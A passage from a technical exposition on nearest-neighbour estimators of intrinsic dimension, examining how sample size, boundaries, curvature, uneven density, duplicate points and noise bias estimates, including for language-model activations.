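Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator with k = 20 on simulated data of known dimension. For each dimension, they generated 20 data sets of 5,000 points spread evenly through a ball. Both estimators underestimated the dimension, and the shortfall grew drastically as the true dimension increased. Other choices of k did not remove the shortfall.

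The boundary explains much of this result. In a 50-dimensional ball, 99.5% of the volume lies in the outer tenth of the radius, so almost every point is near the surface. The nearest neighbours are also far away. A ball around the centre must have 84% of the full radius to contain one of the 5,000 points on average. Around a point near the surface, much of a ball that size would lie outside the data.

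The number of coordinates, or ambient dimension, hardly affects the estimate. When Schulte and Rügamer fixed the true dimension at 50 and varied the ambient dimension, the estimates stayed almost the same. So the fact that an activation has 4,096 coordinates is not in itself a reason to expect a low estimate.

Intrinsic dimension can be underestimated even when the data have no boundary. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured how neighbour ratios behave in Gaussian clouds, which have no edge. They averaged −log(log μ) over the points. Under constant density this average is log d + 0.577, so subtracting 0.577 and taking the exponential gives an estimate of d. The next table applies this conversion to the straight lines they fitted to Gaussian clouds of 10 to 40 dimensions. The lines are approximate, so the values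 in the table are too.

| Points N | Estimate when d = 20 | Estimate when d = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 18 | 32 |
| 500,000 | 19 | 33 |

At N = 10,000 the estimate is about 13% too low in 20 dimensions and 25% too low in 40. Because the shortfall grows with dimension, doubling the true dimension from 20 to 40 multiplies the estimate by only 1.7.

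### The Eckmann–Ruelle bound

Binnie and colleagues explain that the number of points needed to explore a region fully grows exponentially with its dimension. Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle turned this idea into a much-quoted bound in 1992. They derived it for the correlation dimension, which measures how quickly the share of pairs of points closer than r grows with r.

A cloud of N points has about N²/2 pairs. If the cloud has size R, the expected number of pairs closer than r is roughly (N²/2)(r/R)^d. Measuring a slope requires a range of distances, so suppose that r has to go down to a tenth of R. At least a few pairs must be that close, which requires N² to be larger than about 10^d, or

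d < 2 log₁₀ N

The bound is 8 for 10,000 points and 12 for a million. A dimension of 20 would require ten billion points.

The bound on the correlation method does not apply to nearest-neighbour estimates. The correlation method needs enough pairs within a chosen radius, whereas TwoNN uses the distances to each point's first two neighbours, however large, and so always obtains N ratios. For 2,500 points the bound is 6.8, yet Facco and colleagues obtained 14.09 for their 14-dimensional cube without edges. The cube's density is constant, so distant neighbours do not bias the estimate. An estimate above the bound can still be wrong. For Capelli's 200,000 configurations the bound is 10.6, and TwoNN gave 15.6 when the correct value was 24.

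The argument about scale does carry over to nearest neighbours, but it requires more points. For a typical neighbour to lie within a tenth of the cloud's size, N^(−1/d) must be below 0.1, so N must exceed 10^d instead of 10^(d/2). The requirement is higher because the closest few pairs in the whole cloud are much closer together than a typical point and its nearest neighbour. A sample of 10,000 points meets this condition only up to four dimensions. In higher dimensions, the accuracy depends on how even the density is over large distances, which can't be determined from N alone.

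### Reading the estimate as a lower bound

According to Schulte and Rügamer, researchers who study neural networks usually respond to underestimation by calling the estimate a lower bound. The molecule, the balls and the high-dimensional Gaussian clouds all support this interpretation, but the estimate is not always a lower bound. Capelli's derivation does not determine the signs of C₂ and C₄, and noise can raise an estimate above the dimension of interest.

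Real data can also give estimates that fall as N grows. Ong and colleagues found this for Isolet, a set of 7,797 recordings of people speaking the letters of the alphabet, with 617 features per recording. The estimates from L2N2 (their own method), TwoNN and GRIDE decreased with more points and ended between about 10 and 12. The small samples probably exaggerated the dimension, or the data have different dimensions at different distances. It is less likely that each estimate is a lower bound on the limiting dimension, in which case the smaller samples would have given the better estimates.

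Schulte and Rügamer object that even a valid lower bound supports comparisons only if its bias is consistent. They prove that the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next in networks that meet a mild smoothness condition, but the estimates do increase. Treating the estimates as lower bounds therefore does not justify conclusions about which layer has the higher dimension.

### Calibrating on known data

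L2N2 corrects for sample size by comparison with data of known dimension. Ong and colleagues generated 1,000 Gaussian clouds for each sample size and dimension, computed the average of −log(log μ) in each, and fitted a straight line:

average = α log d + β

To estimate the dimension d of a new cloud, one computes the same average and solves for d, which gives d = exp((average − β)/α). The paper's printed formula multiplies by α and adds β instead, but that form does not match its tabulated constants. The constants depend on N and need fitting only once. In theory, α tends to 1 and β to 0.577 as N grows. When fitted over 1 to 20 dimensions, α was 0.93 at N = 2,500 and 0.98 at N = 500,000. When fitted over 10 to 40 dimensions, it was 0.76 and 0.85 at the same sample sizes, so even 500,000 points were far from the limit.

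Ong and colleagues tested L2N2 on 24 standard artificial data sets with dimensions from 1 to 70. The table gives the average percentage error for several estimators.

| Estimator | 625 points | 1,250 points | 2,500 points | 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2N2 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| TwoNN | 13.5 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| GRIDE | 13.9 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 22.3 | 20.3 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
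| Correlation dimension | 26.3 | 26.5 | 21.0 | 19.1 |

L2N2 had the lowest error of the 15 methods compared at every sample size, but its error was at most about one percentage point lower than TwoNN's. Its advantage was clearer on spheres. For 2,500 points on a 10-dimensional sphere, L2N2 gave an estimate of 10.05, compared with 9.40 for TwoNN and GRIDE and 9.26 for maximum likelihood.

The comparison was not equally fair to every method. The figures for the other methods come from the survey by Binnie and colleagues and use settings that minimise the error on this benchmark, which puts L2N2 at a disadvantage. But L2N2 also had advantages. Ong and colleagues calibrated it on Gaussian clouds because these gave the best results, 21 of the 24 data sets have dimensions within the calibrated range of 1 to 20, and one of the 24 is a 20-dimensional Gaussian.

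Most of the remaining error is systematic. An eightfold increase in N should reduce random error by a factor of 2.8, but L2N2's error fell by a factor of only 1.4. With 500,000 points, the error was still 6.4%, about half its value with 625 points.

The correction relies on the new data departing from constant density as a Gaussian cloud does. Points spread evenly in 20 dimensions without edges need no correction, but at N = 2,500 the calibration would raise their estimate from 20 to 22.6. Calibrating on 10 to 40 dimensions instead would raise it to 25.4. The result therefore depends on a guess about the dimension being measured, although Ong and colleagues recommend using an approximate range where one is known.

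The correction would be far too small for the molecule. If the uncalibrated L2N2 value at N = 10,000 equalled TwoNN's 13.1, calibrating with either range would raise it to only about 14. Unlike a Gaussian cloud, which varies equally in all directions, the molecule moves a long way in a few directions and very little in the rest. Activations whose variance is concentrated in a few directions would have the same problem.

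Ong and colleagues call their estimator universal because they prove that it converges to the true dimension for a wide class of distributions. The proof assumes unlimited data and a density bounded away from zero, which excludes the Gaussian used for calibration. It therefore does not guarantee that the corrected value is accurate at any particular N. Earlier work had already proved the same convergence for the maximum-likelihood estimator.

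On images of handwritten digits, whose true dimension is unknown, L2N2 gave higher values than TwoNN. Ong and colleagues then trained autoencoders, networks that compress each image to a few numbers and reconstruct it. The reconstruction error was about 20% higher when they compressed to the TwoNN value than to the L2N2 value, and using more numbers than the L2N2 value didn't reduce it further. This supports the higher estimate only loosely, because a network may need more numbers than the intrinsic dimension, just as ordinary coordinates use three numbers for a point on the two-dimensional surface of a sphere.

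### Search points and query points

N has two separable roles in a nearest-neighbour estimate. The points searched for neighbours determine the distances, and hence the systematic error. The query points, whose ratios enter the average, determine most of the random error.

Ong and colleagues saved computation by searching the full data set for neighbours but computing ratios for only 2,500 randomly chosen points. With 500,000 points to search, the average benchmark error was 6.9%, compared with 6.4% when they computed ratios for every point. The error was 10.0% when they discarded all but 2,500 points before the search.

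For a trimmed TwoNN fit with a relative error of 1.2/√n, reducing the random error to 5% takes about 580 query points, and reducing it to 1% takes 14,400. Adding queries beyond the desired precision has little benefit, but enlarging the search set still brings the neighbours closer. A report of such an estimate should therefore state both the number of queries and the size of the search set. If it states only the number of queries, readers will assume that the neighbours were farther away than they were.

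### What counts as an independent sample

Successive configurations of a molecule, like successive tokens of one answer, are not independent draws. Capelli tested the effect of this dependence by holding N fixed and varying the time between configurations. The estimate did not shift systematically, which he attributes to the particular molecule. One state accounts for all but 2.8% of its configurations, so even a short stretch of simulation that misses the rarer state is nearly representative.

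He expects a different result for a system that moves slowly between several common states. A short stretch would cover only one of them, so the estimate would describe only that state. The N points would also be packed into a smaller region, so their neighbours would be closer, as in a larger sample. This would raise the estimate where estimates rise with N.

The same reasoning applies to 10,000 tokens from ten answers, which may cover far less of the range of possible activations than one token from each of 10,000 answers. A researcher can repeat Capelli's check by holding N fixed and varying how many answers the tokens come from. If the estimate changes, N tokens from a few answers cannot be treated as N independent tokens. The change alone does not measure bias, because it may reflect a real difference between the variation within an answer and the variation between answers.

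Dependence between points can distort the ratios in either direction. Suppose successive points lay at equal steps along a smooth path, and each point's two nearest neighbours were the ones just before and after it. The two distances would be about the same, so every ratio would be close to 1 and the estimated dimension would be very large. If the steps were irregular, the estimated dimension would be close to 1. Tokens need not follow a smooth path, so it is worth checking how often a token's nearest neighbour comes from the same answer.

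Dependence also makes the usual formulas underestimate the error. One remedy is to compute an estimate from each of several groups of answers and use the spread between the estimates to measure the error, as Capelli did with his ten simulations.

### Duplicate points

If two points coincide, their nearest-neighbour distance is zero and the ratio μ is infinite. A single such pair makes the estimate from the likelihood form of TwoNN zero. If three points coincide, their first two neighbour distances are both zero and μ is undefined.

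Near-duplicates are more dangerous because they cause no error message. Suppose 1,000 points have a dimension of 20, so that their log ratios add up to about 50. If two of the points differ only by rounding, and each is a million times closer to the other than to its second-nearest neighbour, each adds 13.8 to the sum and the estimate falls from 20 to 12.9. The trimmed line fit avoids this as long as such points make up less than the tenth of the data it discards.

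Exact duplicates occur naturally in language model activations. A model computes the same activation whenever the same token follows the same text, so prompts with a common opening produce identical activations throughout that opening. Schulte and Rügamer note that each token has a fixed vector at the input, so every repetition of a token is a duplicate there.

Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, remove duplicate vectors before sampling tokens. The N to report is the number of points that remain. Removing duplicates also changes the distribution, because a common activation then counts no more than a rare one.

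Resampling can create duplicates as well. The bootstrap, a standard way to estimate uncertainty, draws N points from the sample with replacement, so the new sample contains only about 63% of the original points and the rest are copies. Drawing smaller subsets without replacement avoids copies but increases the distances between neighbours. Capelli instead resampled whole simulations, which keeps the point clouds intact.

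### Agreement between data splits

Machine-learning data sets are usually divided into training, validation and test splits. Ruppik and colleagues describe their average local dimension as stable across these splits.

Ruppik and colleagues examined RoBERTa, a language model that produces vectors of 768 numbers. For each of 60,000 sampled tokens, they found its 128 nearest neighbours and ran TwoNN on that neighbourhood alone, then averaged the results over the tokens. For a collection of dialogues, they varied the number of text sequences from 2,000 to 16,000 and repeated the sampling with five random seeds. The averages agreed between the training, validation and test splits, and they stabilised as the number of sequences grew. They also stabilised quickly as the number of tokens grew from 10,000 to 100,000.

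Agreement between splits shows that the random error is small, but the systematic error can still be large, because splits with similar content, sampled in the same way, have similar neighbour distances and therefore the same bias. The estimates from Capelli's ten simulations agreed closely at every large N but were all far below 24. Likewise, two Gaussian clouds of 10,000 points in 40 dimensions would give similar estimates, both near 30.

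The estimate's stability as tokens are added is also weaker evidence than it appears. If the density is even around a token, its 128 nearest neighbours fill a ball evenly. A larger sample shrinks the ball, but it still holds 128 points, and shrinking it doesn't change any distance ratio. The average local estimate then depends on the true dimension and the number of neighbours, and hardly at all on N.

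The bias of such a local estimate can be considerable. TwoNN uses only the 128 points, so the edge of the neighbourhood acts as a boundary, as in Schulte and Rügamer's balls but with far fewer points. As a rough guide to the size of the bias, the estimate for Capelli's five-dimensional cube was 15% too low with 100 points. Adding tokens while keeping the neighbourhood at 128 points would not remove this error.

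Ruppik and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute value of the estimate depends on the sample and neighbourhood sizes, and they advise against comparing it between model architectures. They keep these settings fixed and track how the estimate changes as one model trains. For example, the average for BERT, another language model, fell from about 9.9 to 7.3 during the first round of training to recognise emotions. Low variance makes such a change reliably detectable, even if both values are too low.

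## Choosing the neighbourhood size under curvature and uneven density

The maximum-likelihood estimator and GRIDE let the researcher choose the number of neighbours, k. A larger k lowers the random error and gives less weight to the shortest distances, which noise distorts most. It also enlarges the ball around each point, and the formulas require constant density and flat data throughout that ball, so curvature or uneven density within it can bias the estimate.

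Denti and colleagues observed both effects with 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. As they used farther neighbours in GRIDE, its estimates clustered more tightly around 2, but a small bias remained because the density was not constant.

Large neighbourhoods can also add random error. Binnie and colleagues compared samples of 5,000 and 625 points from a ten-dimensional sphere. In theory, the variance of the estimates should be 8 times as large in the smaller sample, but the median across their estimators was 15.3 times as large. They suggest that the neighbourhoods in the smaller sample were too wide to be nearly flat.

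### How far k neighbours reach

A simple rule compares the maximum-likelihood estimator with TwoNN. A ball of radius r holds a share ρωr^d of the points, so the k-th neighbour among N points lies at about the distance where

k/N = ρωr^d

TwoNN's farthest neighbour is the second, so among M points it reaches the distance where 2/M = ρωr^d. The two distances are equal when

M = 2N/k

With N = 1,500 and k = 20, M is 150. The farthest neighbour used by the maximum-likelihood estimator is then about as far from each point as the farthest one TwoNN would use on a random subset of 150 points. For GRIDE with orders k and 2k, the farthest neighbour is the 2k-th, so M is N/k.

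The rule assumes constant density out to the k-th neighbour. If the density varies, the rule still gives a rough comparison of settings on one cloud, because the two balls hold the same share of its points. It cannot be used to compare distances between different clouds.

The table applies the rule to 1,500 points. The random errors are percentages of d for the pooled maximum-likelihood formula, which treats the ratios as independent.

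| Neighbours k | Points for TwoNN with the same reach | Distance relative to the second neighbour, d = 2 | The same, d = 10 | The same, d = 20 | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 600 | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 150 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.12 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 30 | 7.07 | 1.48 | 1.22 | 0.3% |

In 20 dimensions, the 100th neighbour is only 22% farther away than the second, but k = 100 is not necessarily safe, because the second neighbour is already far away in a cloud of that size.

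Settings with equal reach also have about the same systematic error. For a given r_k, the nearer neighbours are distributed through the ball according to P(r), however many there are. If P(r) = ρωr^d(1 + cr²), averaging log(r_k/r) over the ball and inverting the result gives

estimate ≈ d + 2cd r_k² / (d + 2)

The number of neighbours affects this error only through r_k. The likelihood form of TwoNN follows the same formula with r_2 in place of r_k. The match is approximate because the distance to the second neighbour varies more from point to point than the distance to the 20th. Matching the mean squared distances gives 150 points in two dimensions, which agrees with the rule, but about 120 in twenty dimensions.

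The random errors still differ greatly, at 8% for TwoNN on 150 points and 0.6% for 20 neighbours among 1,500 points. The second figure is too low because the balls overlap.

For Capelli's molecule, TwoNN estimated a dimension of 13.1 from 10,000 configurations but 7.6 from 100. By the rule, maximum likelihood with 200 neighbours among the 10,000 should also give about 7.6, so the choice of k alone could nearly halve the reported dimension.

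### Curvature

Curvature can move an estimate up or down. On a circle of radius R, the straight-line distance between two points is shorter than the arc between them, so a ball of radius r contains slightly more of the circle than it would of a straight line. The excess grows with r, so the finite-scale dimension is about 1 + r²/(12R²).

A sphere of higher dimension also closes in on itself, which leaves less of it at a given distance than in flat space. Combining the two effects gives

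d(r) ≈ d − d(d − 2) r² / (4(d + 2)R²)

For d = 1 this is the formula for the circle. The two effects cancel for the ordinary two-dimensional sphere, and in higher dimensions the closing-in dominates and lowers the estimate. With 2,500 points on a six-dimensional sphere of radius 1, for example, a ball must have a radius of 0.47 to hold four neighbours and 0.74 to hold 50. The finite-scale dimensions at these radii are 5.8 and 5.6.

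Other shapes give the opposite result. Binnie and colleagues compared this sphere with SO(4), the set of rotations of four-dimensional space. Each rotation is a matrix of 16 numbers, but the set has only six dimensions. As k rose from 4 to 50, the maximum-likelihood estimate settled below six on the sphere and above six on SO(4). Neither shape has edges, and the 2,500 points covered each one uniformly, so the difference must come largely from how the two shapes curve.

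For a two-dimensional surface in ordinary space, the finite-scale dimension is about 2 + (κ₁ − κ₂)²r²/16, where the principal curvatures κ₁ and κ₂ measure how sharply the surface bends in its most and least curved directions. The error is zero at this order when κ₁ = κ₂. For given curvature magnitudes, it is larger on a saddle, where κ₁ and κ₂ have opposite signs, than on a surface where they have the same sign.

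The error is small when the neighbours are close. This is why Facco and colleagues obtained 2.01 for their Swiss roll, which is nearly flat over the distance from a point to its second neighbour. With a much larger k, a ball can reach the next layer of the roll, and the number of points in it then grows faster with radius than on a single sheet.

### The survey's curvature experiments

Binnie and colleagues tested the maximum-likelihood estimator and local principal component analysis, which counts the main directions of variation in each neighbourhood. They sampled bowl-shaped and saddle-shaped surfaces, kept one principal curvature fixed and varied the other. They estimated the dimension at the centre of each surface with 30 values of k from 20 to 165.

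On average, the maximum-likelihood estimate rounded to the correct value of 2 in 27.5 to 29 of the 30 settings, including the largest k. It fell slightly as the second curvature, κ₂, rose from negative to positive, the direction the formula predicts when κ₂ approaches κ₁. It also fell as k increased, but part of that decrease may come instead from the k − 1 numerator in the survey's printed formula, which inflates the average by 5.6% at k = 20 but only 0.6% at k = 165.

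Local principal component analysis was much more sensitive. On a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, its estimate rose to three dimensions on the inner side as k grew, and the error then spread outwards. A wide patch curves out of its plane, and the method counts the curve as another dimension.

The maximum-likelihood estimator also gave a rounded value of 3 at some points of the torus, but these points were spread evenly, and there were fewer of them with larger neighbourhoods. Random error probably explains most of them. At k = 20, a single local estimate on a two-dimensional surface has a standard error of about 0.5, so values above 2.5 are common.

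Binnie and colleagues suggest that methods based on distances from a central point resist curvature better than methods that fit a flat subspace. Their surface experiments support this only in two dimensions. On the benchmark's nonlinear data sets with more than six dimensions, they found no estimator satisfactory.

### Uneven density

A steady slope in density largely cancels out within a ball. A peak lowers the estimate because the number of points in the ball grows more slowly than r^d, and a trough has the opposite effect.

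The formula for small r covers only gradual changes. Clusters can produce much larger errors when k exceeds the number of points in each. Suppose a ten-dimensional cloud consists of tight clusters of ten points. Each point has nine neighbours at a distance of about 0.01 and the next at about 1. With k = 20, the nine close neighbours each contribute log 100 = 4.6 to the sum of logarithms, and the other ten contribute about 0.1 each. The local estimate is 19/42.4 = 0.45. TwoNN would use only distances within a cluster, so it could still recover the dimension of the variation within the cluster.

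A fixed k also gives balls of different sizes. In a sparse region, 20 neighbours may stretch across several clusters, while in a dense region they may occupy a tiny part of one. A fixed radius may instead enclose hundreds of points in one place and none in another.

### Boundaries

Boundaries usually lower the estimate because part of a ball near an edge is empty. They always lower it when points are spread evenly through a convex region, such as a solid ball or a cube. Shrinking the part of the region inside a ball of radius r by a factor m towards the ball's centre gives a copy that still lies inside the region, so the ball of radius r/m contains at least a share m^(−d) of the points in the larger one. TwoNN's ratio μ therefore exceeds m with probability at least m^(−d), so the ratios are too large on average, which makes the estimated dimension too low.

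Facco and colleagues nevertheless state that sharp boundaries make TwoNN overestimate the dimension of cubes and Gaussian distributions, whereas Binnie and colleagues link boundaries to underestimation. For cubes, the convexity argument supports underestimation. So does Capelli's low estimate for a five-dimensional cube, which came from the same trimmed line fit.

The disagreement may arise partly because Facco and colleagues discuss cubes and Gaussians together. A Gaussian has no boundary, and its density declines away from the centre. A point in the tails has more of the cloud on one side, and the average density inside a ball around it can rise as the ball grows, which raises the estimate. An overestimate for a Gaussian would therefore not show that edges raise estimates.

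Joining the opposite faces of a cube removes its boundary, but Facco and colleagues caution that it also creates correlations between distances when neighbours are far apart relative to the cube's size. This applies to their 14-dimensional test, where the second neighbour among 2,500 points is typically about 0.62 of the cube's side length away. Their estimate after trimming, 13.91, is close to the true value, but they obtained it with even density and no edges, conditions that real activations may not meet.

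Boundary effects don't always grow with dimension. Binnie and colleagues give the example of a sphere of dimension d − 1 extended along a line segment from −1 to 1. The share of its volume within a given distance of the two ends is the same for every d, whereas the share of a solid ball's volume near its surface grows with d. Edges can also raise the estimate instead of lowering it, because a ball that reaches across a gap in the data suddenly gains points from the other side.

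### Heavy tails and outliers

Heavy tails can move the estimate in either direction. Facco and colleagues explain that heavy tails make a point's second neighbour more likely to be much farther away than its first. The resulting large distance ratios lowered their estimate for 20-dimensional Cauchy data to 6.05, and after trimming the estimate was 22.16.

An isolated point has the opposite effect. If it is 100 units from a cluster one unit wide, all its neighbours are at nearly the same distance, so μ is at most about 1.01 and the local dimension estimate is at least about 100. Trimming the largest ratios does not remove such points. In the pooled likelihood form they add almost nothing to the sum of logarithms, so if they make up 5% of the cloud, they raise the estimate by about 5%. Facco and colleagues attribute the slight overestimate in their trimmed Cauchy results to outliers, which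 may have raised the estimate in this way.

A moderate number of outliers need not be a serious problem. Binnie and colleagues took 2,500 points on a six-dimensional sphere and multiplied the coordinates of 125 of them by random factors between 3 and 6. Most estimators' results changed little.

### Why tuned settings often fail to transfer

When the dimension of the data is known, one can choose the k that gives the right answer. Binnie and colleagues tested whether such choices generalise. For each estimator and each benchmark data set, they found the setting with the smallest error. They then compared the result with that of a single setting chosen to work well across the whole benchmark.

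The differences were largest for methods with several settings. The table shows results for local principal component analysis on three nonlinear data sets of 5,000 points each.

| True dimension | Number of coordinates | Estimate with the best setting for that data set | Estimate with one setting for all data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 36 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| 12 | 72 | 12.0 | 23.0 |

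Getting the correct answers in the third column required knowing the dimension in advance. Even the single setting had an advantage, because Binnie and colleagues chose it using the same benchmark. They conclude that overfitting is frequent and that many estimators may not generalise beyond the data used to test them.

TwoNN and GRIDE have fewer settings and depended less on tuning, especially on low-dimensional data without complicated curvature. GRIDE often worked well with the first and second neighbours. This supports starting with a small neighbourhood on clean data, but a small neighbourhood may not suit noisy activations. Binnie and colleagues recommend trying a range of settings and estimators. One can then check for a range of k over which the estimate is stable.

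### Choosing a neighbourhood for each point

A method can choose k separately for each point by enlarging the point's neighbourhood until the density appears to change. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) does this with an algorithm named ABIDE.

ABIDE begins with TwoNN's estimate of d, because it needs a dimension to turn distances into volumes. For a point i and a trial value of k, it computes V_i = ωr_k^d, the volume of the ball that reaches the k-th neighbour. It computes the corresponding volume V_j around the (k + 1)-th neighbour of i. The estimated densities are k/V_i and k/V_j, and the test statistic is

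D = 2k log[ (V_i + V_j)² / (4V_iV_j) ]

D is zero when the two volumes are equal and grows as they diverge. If the true densities are equal, D approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For each point, Di Noia and colleagues increase k until D reaches 6.635, the 1% threshold, or k reaches 350. The value of k at which the search stops is that point's neighbourhood size, k*.

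The next step estimates the dimension from counts. The outer ball around each point has radius r_k* and contains k* − 1 neighbours, leaving out the one on its surface. An inner ball has τ times that radius. Under constant density, each neighbour in the outer ball lies in the inner one with probability τ^d. Adding the inner counts A and the outer counts B over all points gives

d = log(ΣA / ΣB) / log τ

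The variance of the dimension estimate is lowest when the inner ball has about 20% of the outer ball's volume, so ABIDE sets the ratio of their radii to τ = 0.2032^(1/d), where d is the current dimension estimate. It then repeats the neighbourhood search with the new d. Di Noia and colleagues ran five rounds, but most of the change came in the first two.

The repetition matters because the search can stop too early when the dimension is overestimated. In one example, 1,000 points lie near a sine curve with slight noise. TwoNN estimates a dimension of about 2, so ABIDE first treats the neighbourhoods as discs. A disc wider than the noise extends into empty space, where the density appears to drop, and this can stop the search. The neighbourhoods are still large enough to lower the estimate to about 1.3. The next search uses this lower dimension and can extend farther along the curve, and the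 estimate continues towards 1.

### ABIDE compared with TwoNN and GRIDE

Di Noia and colleagues placed 20,000 points on a twisted two-dimensional strip, with some regions much denser than others, and added noise in 20 dimensions. TwoNN estimated the dimension as about 5 and ABIDE as about 2.35. ABIDE used small neighbourhoods for points near the border of the distribution and large ones for points at the centres of dense regions.

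The method also gave lower estimates on real data.

| Data | Points | TwoNN | ABIDE | Average k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small images of handwritten digits | 3,823 | 10.43 | 8.05 | 9 |
| Larger images of handwritten digits | 70,000 | 15.19 | 13.47 | 6.5 |
| Configurations of a small peptide | 3,758 | 6.78 | 5.55 | 10 |

Di Noia and colleagues suggest that the reductions most likely come from TwoNN's sensitivity to noise. But the true dimensions are unknown, and wider neighbourhoods can lower an estimate even without noise. By the 2N/k rule, nine neighbours among 3,823 points extend about as far as TwoNN's two neighbours among 850 points. Running TwoNN on random subsets of 850 points would show how much of the fall from 10.43 to 8.05 comes from the wider neighbourhood alone.

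Di Noia and colleagues also checked whether the inner counts followed the distribution that constant density implies. The p-values for the three data sets were about 10^(−14), 10^(−55) and 10^(−25), so the model did not fit any of them exactly. They use these values only for comparison, because in a large sample even a small departure from the model can produce a very low p-value. ABIDE generally fit better than a fixed k or a fixed radius.

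GRIDE can use the same search, with k* as the outer neighbour and half of k* as the inner one. This adaptive GRIDE behaved much like ABIDE in simulations. On a noisy two-dimensional surface, their estimates stayed closer to 2 than those of maximum likelihood and three other methods with 20 neighbours. Di Noia and colleagues did not include GRIDE with fixed orders in that comparison, so the results do not show how much the adaptive search improves on a well-chosen fixed pair.

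### Limits of adaptive neighbourhoods in small samples

The proofs that ABIDE converges to the true dimension assume that N grows without limit. Because k cannot exceed 350, each neighbourhood then shrinks towards a point, and the density within it becomes effectively constant. In a small sample, even the first few neighbours may be so far away that the density varies noticeably between them.

The density test is also weak when k is small. By the formula for D, the search stops at k = 5 only if the two estimated densities differ by a factor of at least 5.6. The required factor is 3.3 at k = 10 and 1.4 at k = 100. A neighbourhood of ten points can therefore pass the test even if the density doubles across it. In a sample of 1,500 points, such a neighbourhood reaches as far as TwoNN does in a sample of 300.

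Choosing the neighbourhood size is harder in high dimensions. In tests on Gaussian data, Di Noia and colleagues found that the average k* fell as the dimension rose, even though the neighbours were farther away. This leaves few points for detecting a change in density, and the estimate gains less precision over TwoNN.

Repeated testing has the opposite effect, making some neighbourhoods smaller than they need to be, because each increase in k adds another test that could stop the search by chance. Stricter thresholds changed the estimates little when the sample was large enough. Di Noia and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold when substantial noise is suspected, but this also lets neighbourhoods grow across real changes in density.

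Constant density does not guarantee flatness either. On a uniformly covered sphere, only chance or the cap of 350 neighbours stops the search. With 2,500 points on a six-dimensional sphere, a ball holding 350 neighbours has a finite-scale dimension of about 5.0. The test cannot detect this error, because curvature affects the volumes around all the points equally.

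## Recognising and correcting the effect of noise

Noise scatters points around the shape they were sampled from, and this added thickness raises nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension. The noisy spiral of Denti and colleagues has a true dimension of 1, but TwoNN's estimate from its 5,000 points is 2.99, almost exactly the number of coordinates, which is three.

In the version of the spiral published in 2022, the generating variable u runs from about 1.8 to 6.3, and the curve is about 41 units long. Without noise, successive points would be about 0.008 apart. Denti and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to x and y and 1 to z. (A figure caption gives these numbers as variances, but the result would be much the same.) A typical point is then roughly 0.2 from its nearest neighbour, well below the standard deviations of the noise, and at that distance the points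 fill a three-dimensional tube.

Farther neighbours are separated by more than the width of the tube. The middle column of the table shows how far one would have to search along the curve, in each direction, to find the farther neighbour if there were no noise.

| Neighbour orders | Reach along the clean curve | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (TwoNN) | 0.008 | 2.99 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.016 | 3.01 |
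| 100 and 200 | 0.8 | 2.70 |
| 250 and 500 | 2 | 1.56 |
| 750 and 1,500 | 6 | 1.00 |

The estimate falls once the balls reach farther than the noise. The accuracy of the final value is partly luck, because two errors roughly cancel. Balls that hold 30% of the points often extend past the ends of the curve, which by a rough calculation would alone lower the estimate by about 7%, so noise or curvature must still be raising it by a similar amount.

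The *Tutorial* for DADApy, a Python package for this kind of analysis, shows the same effect on a Swiss roll, which is a two-dimensional sheet. With noise of 0.3 on each coordinate, TwoNN estimates the sheet's dimension as 2.91. The roll is about 20 units across, but the typical distance between neighbours is 0.40, close to the size of the noise.

### How noise changes the distances

In three coordinates, noise can add at most two to the estimated dimension of a curve. An activation has thousands of coordinates, so the error can be much larger. The error also begins while the distances between neighbours are still much larger than the noise on any one coordinate.

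Capelli derives the size of the error. Let r be the distance between two points before noise, and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each of their D coordinates. The difference between the two noise vectors, η, has variance 2σ² in every coordinate. The new distance s satisfies

s² = r² + 2 r·η + |η|²

where r·η is the product of η with the vector that joins the two clean points. This middle term is zero on average. The last term is a sum of D squares with mean 2Dσ², and when D is large it varies little from pair to pair, by a relative amount of √(2/D). If r is much larger than σ, and r² is much larger than the variation in |η|², then

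s² ≈ r² + 2Dσ²

Noise therefore adds about the same constant to every squared distance. The order of the neighbours hardly changes, but their distance ratios move closer to 1, which raises the estimated dimension. If a point's first two neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.1, the local TwoNN estimate is 10.5. If noise then adds 2Dσ² = 1 to each squared distance, the distances become 1.414 and 1.487, and the estimate rises to 20.0.

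The general formula follows from the finite-scale dimension, the slope of log P against the logarithm of distance. Differentiating s² = r² + 2Dσ² gives s ds = r dr, so a 1% change in s corresponds to a change of s²/r² per cent in r. The slope grows by the same factor:

measured dimension ≈ d(r) × (1 + 2Dσ²/r²)

Strictly, only noise in the D − d directions at right angles to the data thickens the shape. Noise along the data moves points around within the shape and blurs their density. The difference between D − d and D is negligible when D is far larger than d, but it helps to explain a result of Binnie and colleagues, who added noise to spheres recorded in 11 coordinates. Local principal component analysis and another estimator, MiND_ML, did very well with and without noise on a ten-dimensional sphere, which leaves only one direction at right angles. On a six-dimensional sphere, which leaves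 five, a small amount of noise made both overestimate significantly.

### Why more data make it worse

The typical neighbour distance shrinks as N^(−1/d), so the noise term 2Dσ²/r² grows as N^(+2/d). Capelli combines it with the geometric term, which shrinks as N^(−2/d):

estimate from N points ≈ d + C₂ N^(−2/d) + B₂ N^(+2/d)

The coefficient B₂ is proportional to Dσ². The geometric error dominates in small samples and the noise error in large ones, so d can be recovered only if both are small over some intermediate range of N. The product of the two errors also leaves a small constant, which shifts the fitted d slightly.

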